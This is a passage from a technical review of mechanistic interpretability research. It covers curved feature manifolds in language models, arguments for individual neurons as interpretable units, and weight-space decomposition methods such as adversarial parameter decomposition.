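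Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama got 29 and 143. The team fitted a circle to the activations for the starting day, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral encodes the day in the point's angle.

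The circle also seems continuous. When the text included "very late" with a given day, Mistral's activation shifted toward the next day. Olah had suggested this kind of result as a reason to treat the days as one multidimensional feature instead of separate ones.

These experiments show that the models get the starting day from its position on the circle, but not that they add by rotating. Small networks trained only on modular addition do calculate with circles. GPT-2 also has circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a network can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

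### A network that stores position as size

The circles are compatible with the weak form of the hypothesis, but in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a case that is not. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running state, to memorize and repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. To learn how a network stored the tokens, they edited its state to change one token and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. Each kind of edit was based on a different assumption about how the network stored the sequence.

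| What the edit assumes | 48 numbers in the state | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, yet edits that assumed linear subspaces almost never worked on them. These networks use the same direction for a token wherever it appears, and mark its position by its size. Suppose, for simplicity, that the size falls tenfold with each position. After reading the tokens A, B and C, the state would be

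state = A + 0.1B + 0.01C.

A is by far the largest part of the state, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and removes A from the state, which leaves B as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The representation needs only 30 directions, one for each possible token. Giving every token a separate direction in every position would take nearly 300.

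The representation is still a sum of token vectors, but a vector's length now encodes the token's position rather than its intensity. In the example, making B's vector ten times longer would move B to the first position. No subspace contains only the second token, because any direction cuts through all the layers of the onion.

The table also shows why a successful edit does not prove how a network stores something. The edits based on size worked on the largest networks, even though those networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the edits can imitate how those networks store tokens closely enough to work.

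It is unclear how much this case matters for language models. An onion is suited only to reading a sequence in order, the networks that relied on it were tiny, and the team did not test transformers. The team suggests that large models could face similar pressure because they must fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream.

### Counting characters

The most detailed study of a curved feature in a large model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025), explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Much of the text that models learn from has a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line has so far, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is, although its input consists only of tokens of varying length.

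When the team averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear regression on an early layer still accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a line. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model predicted a line break. Ablating the curve's subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

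To fit 150 counts on a straight line, the model would have to make the vectors for high counts enormous or put neighboring counts too close together to tell apart. A straight line would also make it hard to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two tokens by transforming their vectors and measuring the overlap between them. If the count and the width were each a single number, the overlap would essentially be their product, which has no special value when the two are nearly equal.

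When counts and line widths are represented as curves, an attention head can rotate one curve to align each count with a slightly larger width. The head then attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. The rotation raises the largest overlap between count and width vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1.

One such head responds about equally when 5 characters remain and when 17 do, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted that there had to be others. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

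Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to make the model fail. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Of the 180 two-character strings the team tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code.

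Simple geometric shapes do not always fit a model's representations well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealized helix fitted to a language model's representations of character counts from 20 to 300 accounted for only 18% of the variance. Ablating the helix's dimensions had little effect except on wider lines.

### Why curves arise and what distances on them mean

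Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a general theory in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two colors, for example, can be measured around a color wheel. Their first assumption is that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The directions must then form a loop for a cyclical feature and an open curve for a feature that runs from low to high.

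Some features lie along curves, possibly because later layers read activations through weighted sums. Suppose a feature's value z runs from 0 to 1. If the network stores only z, a weighted sum can rise or fall steadily with z, but it cannot pick out the middle of the range. If the network also stores z² in another dimension, later layers can compute 4z − 4z², which is 0 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle. The stored points (z, z²) then lie on a curve. Each additional function that later layers need to read may bend the curve into another dimension.

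The second assumption links distances in the network to distances between values. If two values are a small distance δ apart, the overlap between their directions is some smooth function g(δ²), which equals 1 at δ = 0 and falls as δ grows. For small δ, the overlap is therefore about 1 + g′(0)δ², where g′(0) is a negative number. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their overlap, so

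distance between the directions ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × δ.

Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path between values. Distances along the manifold therefore reflect distances between values, even if straight-line distances through the middle do not.

Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's representations of the years of the 20th century. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. The researchers then measured the distance between years by the difference in the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, using 2019 because GPT-2 came out then. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are more than four times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. These distances had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve.

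Distances along a curve also help to predict how a model behaves under steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared distances between Llama 3.1 8B's activations with distances between its answers. For questions about people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. When they steered the model from one day to another along the curve, its answer moved through the days in between, while steering in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbors. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering along a curve.

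A researcher who sees a circle in a plot may have chosen the view that makes it look like one. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the researcher explicitly chooses a shape, such as a circle, a line or a set of clusters, and specifies how far apart a feature's values should be on it. A projection of the activations is fitted to reproduce those distances, then scored on held-out activations. Scores are much worse when the labels are shuffled, so the method does not find shapes in any data it is given.

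But several shapes often score almost equally well, and the method can choose only among the shapes it is given. The best shape also depends on the question. The same dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first, and clusters when it was who was born in spring. The model does seem to use the subspaces, since adding noise to as few as two of their dimensions reduced its accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

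### What a dictionary does with a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve only by breaking it into pieces. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, the autoencoder needs at least three latents to reach every point, because latents cannot have negative strengths. With three latents spaced 120° apart, a day about midway between two of them would need a total strength of almost 2, compared with 1 if it had its own latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favors seven latents, one for each day.

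Someone reading that dictionary would find latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, each easy to interpret. The list would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that a single rotation moves every day forward by two. The reader would have a table of how each day's latent affects the others, rather than one rule. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents cover the curve for character counts, with two or three active at a time. The latents and their interactions may describe the computation accurately, but the curve describes it more simply.

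The latents were still essential to the discovery. The team first tried to work without them and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model tracks the line width separately from the count. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that do not vary along a known scale.

In a more systematic study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it lies in. Ideally, a curve that lies in three dimensions would need only about three latents, all active together. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about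 the decade.

Two training runs may divide the same curve differently, which could be one reason for the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Steering with a single latent often works poorly, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues partly recovered the shapes by grouping latents according to which tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This identified curves they already knew about and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well. Bhalla and colleagues regard all such grouping as a workaround until there are dictionaries whose basic units are shapes.

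### Refutation or extension

One reading is that these cases, such as the day of the week, refute the original picture of features as single directions that each have their own meaning. In the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith cites the circles as evidence that the one-dimensional account is incomplete. Defenders could perhaps describe the circles in the old terms, but only by adding "a lot of epicycles", like the extra circles that astronomers once used to save the theory that planets orbit the Earth. Smith later wrote that the post should have said outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

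The other reading is that features can have more than one dimension and little else has to change. This idea was not purely a later defense of the theory, since "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) had promised an appendix about such features, though Olah admits the team never published it. Existing methods also still apply, because each point on the circle has its own direction. A researcher who cares only about Tuesday can still detect it or steer toward it.

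The second reading fits most of the evidence better. The circles and the character counts contradict the strong form but not the weak one, and the only case here that contradicts both comes from very small recurrent networks. But the extension changes what researchers should count as a unit. Olah points out that a curve contains infinitely many directions, none of them special. If the network's real unit is the whole curve, then each latent captures only a fragment of it, even when every latent has a clear meaning.

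The extension could also become impossible to test. If a feature may have any shape, a researcher could call the entire cloud of activations at a layer one feature, and no observation would count against it. The weak form makes a real claim only if the subspaces are small, the features combine by addition and each feature is irreducible. Engels and colleagues point out that these conditions make their version stricter than the original hypothesis, which could treat a plane as two features because it did not require features to be independent of each other. However, their definition of irreducibility is statistical and does not depend on how the network uses the feature. They also had to relax it into a matter of degree.

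Work on particular shapes has produced predictions that could have failed, such as the additional heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the effect of "@@". The logarithmic scale for years is weaker evidence, because Modell and colleagues chose it after the calendar scale had failed and tested it on the same activations. A better test would be to check whether the years in a newer model follow the same formula with that model's release date.

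Researchers could also predict a feature's shape from the training text before they look inside the network. Wurgaft and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues, that trace the geometry of concepts such as the days of the week to statistics of that text. If this works more widely, researchers could make such predictions for other features and test them against the network's activations. Prediction will be harder for concepts without an obvious scale. Modell and colleagues give the example of emotions, for which it may be difficult even to propose a reasonable set of distances.

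## The case for individual neurons as the units

Neurons are part of the network, whereas researchers have to train a dictionary to get latents, and the latents they get depend partly on how they train it. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, and anyone who runs the model on the same text gets the same activations. For years most researchers considered neurons too muddled to serve as units, but in 2026 several teams argued that the field had given up on them too early.

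### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Early evidence suggested that neurons are not arbitrary axes. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many visual concepts matched individual units in a 256-unit layer of an image network. It then rotated the layer's axes at random, which mixes the units together but keeps all the information. The larger the rotation, the fewer concepts matched. If units matched concepts only by luck, the rotated axes should have matched just as many.

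Language models looked much less promising. Cammarata recalls that in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But when Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time, they found that some features each had a single highly relevant neuron.

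Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace the move away from neurons to three observations:

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and automated descriptions of them often fit poorly.
- Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers.
- Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

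### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits built from neurons have to be larger than circuits built from latents. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". To test a proposed circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the preference survived. They also ablated only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

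Two choices of method had made neurons look like worse units than they are. First, earlier comparisons used the outputs of an MLP layer, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Those outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating each unit's influence was noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which holds the nonlinear steps fixed for a given input so that a unit's influence on the output is easy to calculate.

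With both changes, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching circuits made of latents. A circuit of neurons also needs no error nodes, because it involves no approximation.

Arora and colleagues then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier study of a different model had used a trained dictionary to find separate steps for Texas and Austin. In Llama, they traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the earlier study, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

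This shows that neurons can isolate a behavior as well as latents can, but not that the resulting explanation is short. The tidy Texas circuit omits more than 200 of the neurons the method found. In the agreement task, preserving just over 80% of the behavior required about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

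### Another look at the car circuit

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the evidence that had originally made superposition convincing. "Zoom In" described a car detector whose signal spread across several dog neurons, supposedly so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If nothing recovers the signal, the dog neurons are not storing it, and they may just respond to something that cars and dogs share. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also found that a neuron responding to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to the two. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit like the one in "Zoom In".

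Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several neurons for specific kinds.

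Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops further meanings from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the network had combined two unrelated meanings.

In the toy model of superposition, features share a dimension when they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. On Cammarata's account, neurons grow by offshoots, so the concepts that share a neuron should be related, at least through the neuron's history. The smaller networks favor Cammarata's account, because under superposition we would expect more unrelated mixtures when space is short. But almost any two concepts have some connection, and someone looking for one will probably find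 it. In a fairer test, judges would compare the concepts that share a neuron with randomly paired ones, without knowing which were which.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

Many recent language models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the ones in older networks. If h is the vector entering the layer, a gated neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where g and u are two lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. Because u · h can be negative, so can the activation, in which case the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles and counts them separately.

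In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against taking these numbers too literally, since they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

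Counting the poles separately also makes neurons look more specialized. If a neuron responded to chess when positive and to rain when negative, each pole would count as representing one feature. But two unrelated features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension are the simplest case of superposition in the toy model. So the 90% figure doesn't rule out superposition unless a neuron's two poles are usually related.

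A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relies less on a researcher's judgment of what belongs together. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" according to those connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

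They also found that the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on every pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. However, Gao and colleagues' work on dictionaries showed that a small rise in loss can correspond to a great deal of training compute. An average over ordinary text could also hide serious damage to a rare behavior.

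Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used a description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
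- Agents used descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the weakest evidence, because random text is easy to rule out and Heap and colleagues found that descriptions can score well even for random networks. The new text is stronger evidence, because the agents had to extend a description to cases nobody had observed. Still, all three tests mainly concern when a neuron fires, and someone could predict that well without knowing what the whole model will do.

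### What neurons add to the stream

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

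One test used the J-lens, a tool for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words, to read neurons' outputs as words. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is more direct evidence against superposition among neurons than a count of the jobs they do. A neuron can add only multiples of its vector w, so if it served several unrelated features with different effects, w would have to contain something for each of them. Every time the neuron fired, it would then add unwanted concepts that other neurons had to cancel. However, the test could miss contributions that do not correspond to words.

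The other two objections to neurons also looked weaker. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were indeed distributed, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret the neurons involved in recalling it even though no single neuron contained it.

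In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Their outputs worked about as well as trained vectors for steering. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

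### Larger models, other texts and human judges

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. For each, the team measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models too, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

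These figures are far larger than Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons because they cover everything the model needs to predict a token, not just its choice between two verbs. Larger models use a smaller proportion of their neurons for each prediction, but a full account of any one prediction is longer.

inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one part of the model untouched, an expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, their procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% with the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among experts. When the team sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The team has not yet run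 this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

Neurons may look simple because researchers have tested them on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in novel situations, and proposes testing with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

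The best evidence from human judges favors dictionaries. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for experiments on two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group.

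| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues used the similar categories to stop people from solving the task by noticing, say, that only one group contained monkeys, but they think this only partly worked. The dictionaries' advantage was larger in deeper layers. The researchers also checked that the networks' decisions depended on the dictionary directions at least as much as on the neurons.

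These results challenge the claim that neurons are already clean enough. But participants also did fairly well with neurons, given that guessing would have scored 50%. The experiments covered only two older image networks, and participants judged what made a unit respond, not what effect its response had. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would probably score poorly in a similar test for language, even though its output has a clear meaning.

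### Where features still have to share

Even if every neuron had exactly one function, the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap in the residual stream, because a large model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream for this reason, but not among the neurons. One argument against superposition in the neurons is that having it everywhere would create too much interference. Another is that a method for decomposing a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

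The toy model fits this division fairly well. Its central step compresses many features into a shorter list of numbers, as a network does when it writes to the stream. Liu and colleagues' scaling results also concern vectors in the stream, so finding clean neurons would not undermine them.

But crowding in the stream makes circuits harder to read, even when the neurons are clean. The direct connection between two neurons depends on how much the vector one adds to the stream overlaps with the weights the other uses to read from it. The stream has too few dimensions for all these vectors to be perpendicular, so many pairs of neurons will have some connection whether or not it does anything useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call the useless or harmful connections interference weights, and note that they would remain even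 if researchers had a perfect list of features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between latents went unused across millions of tokens because the two latents were never active together. A researcher who read those connections from the weights alone could mistake them for parts of a circuit.

Researchers also found the circles that represent days and the curve that represents character counts in the residual stream. A list of neurons might break such a curve into pieces, as a dictionary of features does.

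### Better units, but a smaller role for superposition

Neurons pass the test of being fixed by the network almost automatically, because researchers have no random seed or dictionary size to choose and nothing is missing from the reconstruction. But individual weights pass that test too, and few people would call a single weight a meaningful part. A stronger reason to take neurons seriously is that many of them seem to have a few describable functions that the rest of the network uses. Those functions are less securely fixed than the neurons, because they depend on how researchers group activations and what threshold they use to separate strong activations from weak ones.

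Neurons are weaker candidates for units that recur across networks. When Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models, the neurons matched less closely than the latents did. Neurons in modern models may match better, but labels for one model's neurons will not automatically apply to another's.

None of this refutes the picture in "Zoom In", which treated a single neuron as the simplest kind of feature and did not include superposition among its three main claims. If Cammarata is right, the picture is stronger, because researchers can study many features and circuits directly, but it loses superposition as the general explanation for confusing neurons. That loss matters to anyone who wants a theory, because superposition came with equations for when features should share space, and recursive generalization has none yet. Recursive generalization does suggest an experiment in which researchers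 could examine a neuron early in training, predict which meanings it will acquire, and then let the training continue.

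## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Latents, curves and the activity of neurons all describe a network's activations. But activations are the results of a computation that the weights carry out. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts and notes that reading a thought doesn't immediately explain the computation behind it. Some researchers therefore look for a network's real parts in its weights.

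A network's weights together form one vector, and training changes the network by moving that vector. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore look for mechanisms in the same space, as vectors called parameter components that add up to the full weight vector. Suppose a model has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved might be scattered over several layers, but one vector in weight space could capture the whole mechanism. Removing that vector should change the model's output only when the model uses the fact.

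A component can span multiple neurons, attention heads and layers, and a network can have more components than neurons. A component can also act on a multidimensional feature. For example, a single component could contain the rotation that moves every day of the week forward by two.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The current version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition, comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

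W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input extends along its read direction v, and outputs its write direction u scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. Pieces that tend to matter together can form a larger component, but Bushnaq and colleagues usually found single pieces interpretable enough to study on their own.

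They train the pieces to meet four conditions:

- Together with the remainder, the pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, barely changes the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A small matrix shows how the second condition works. Let W turn the input (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Here are two ways to split it into rank-one pieces:

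W = (1, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, −1)(0, 1)ᵀ

W = (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(1, −1)ᵀ

The first split has one piece for each input number. One piece turns a into (a, a), and the other turns b into (b, −b). The second split has one piece for each output number, much as if each output were a neuron. In both splits, the pieces add up to W exactly.

For the input (3, 0), W gives (3, 3). In the split by inputs, the pieces give (3, 3) and (0, 0), so removing the second piece changes nothing. In the split by outputs, they give (3, 0) and (0, 3), and both are needed. If a and b are seldom active together, the split by inputs needs fewer pieces, so training should produce that split. But if a and b are both active on every input, each split needs two pieces, so the two splits satisfy the second condition equally well.

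The third condition rules out decompositions that work only when the unneeded pieces are all removed at once. Suppose we add two pieces to the split by inputs, one that outputs (a, 0) and one that outputs (−a, 0). They cancel, so the sum is still W. For the input (3, 0), removing both leaves the correct answer, but removing only the negative one gives (6, 3), so under this condition we can't call both unimportant. Without the condition, a decomposition could contain one made-up piece for each training example and use only that piece for that example. It would reproduce every output as a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the network from it.

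Nobody can test every combination of removals. Instead, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network, the causal importance function, to give each piece a score g between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can take any strength. Training pushes the scores down while keeping the output close to the original model's.

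Some values of r are random. An optimization procedure chooses others to do as much damage as possible, which is why the method is called adversarial. Random tests alone can miss serious errors because the errors partly cancel. If 100 copies of the canceling pair above were all wrongly scored as unimportant, random strengths would typically shift the first output by about 12 for the input (3, 0), but keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one would shift it by 300.

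Limiting each piece to rank one helps keep it simple, but a rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs. Training therefore also penalizes one piece that matters on half of all tokens slightly more than it penalizes two pieces together that each matter on a quarter.

### Three versions in two years

Braun and colleagues' original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It then kept a preset number of the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce that output. It worked on small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew. In the toy model of superposition, for example, it found one component for each feature.

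The attribution-based method was hard to use on anything larger. Every component needed as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on the preset number, and gradients can poorly predict what happens when a component is removed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces, and the gradient estimates with learned importance scores and random removals. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier test networks and in two harder ones.

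*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic version to transformers. In a two-layer model trained to continue a repeated pattern, the method recovered the expected two-step circuit. The paper also decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a piece that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely, but the model could still name Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Christensen and Smith warn that with so little data, training can turn spare pieces into a new computation instead of finding the model's own, so they changed the training procedure to discourage this.

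Random removals were not strict enough for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, they could choose sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. This finding led to the 2026 version.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They decomposed the 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

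They measured how well the pieces reproduce the original model by the loss the pieces achieve together, and by how far into training the original model was when it reached that same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
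| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 scored 10% on the same measure while replacing only one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models may have had very different amounts of training for their size.

The pieces hold up less well when an adversary chooses which ones to remove, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the gap between the original and altered models' output probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when they match. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, while a model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 11.

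Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every possible attack. If a network computes in superposition, its inactive circuits each add a little noise, and an adversary can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition should have more.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to decomposing an MLP layer's weights is a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the layer's output from its input. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of a model's MLP layers with either transcoders or weight pieces. When they trained the transcoders the usual way, to match each layer's output, the weight pieces damaged the model's predictions less at a given level of sparsity. This held for three ways of counting sparsity.

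The advantage was less clear when they trained the transcoders to preserve the model's final output, as the weight pieces do. Some transcoders then did better than the weight pieces under the conditions they were trained for, raising the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42. But transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when given activations that contained errors from earlier layers. The weight pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. Transcoders trained with the errors present failed on the original activations, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of copying what each layer does.

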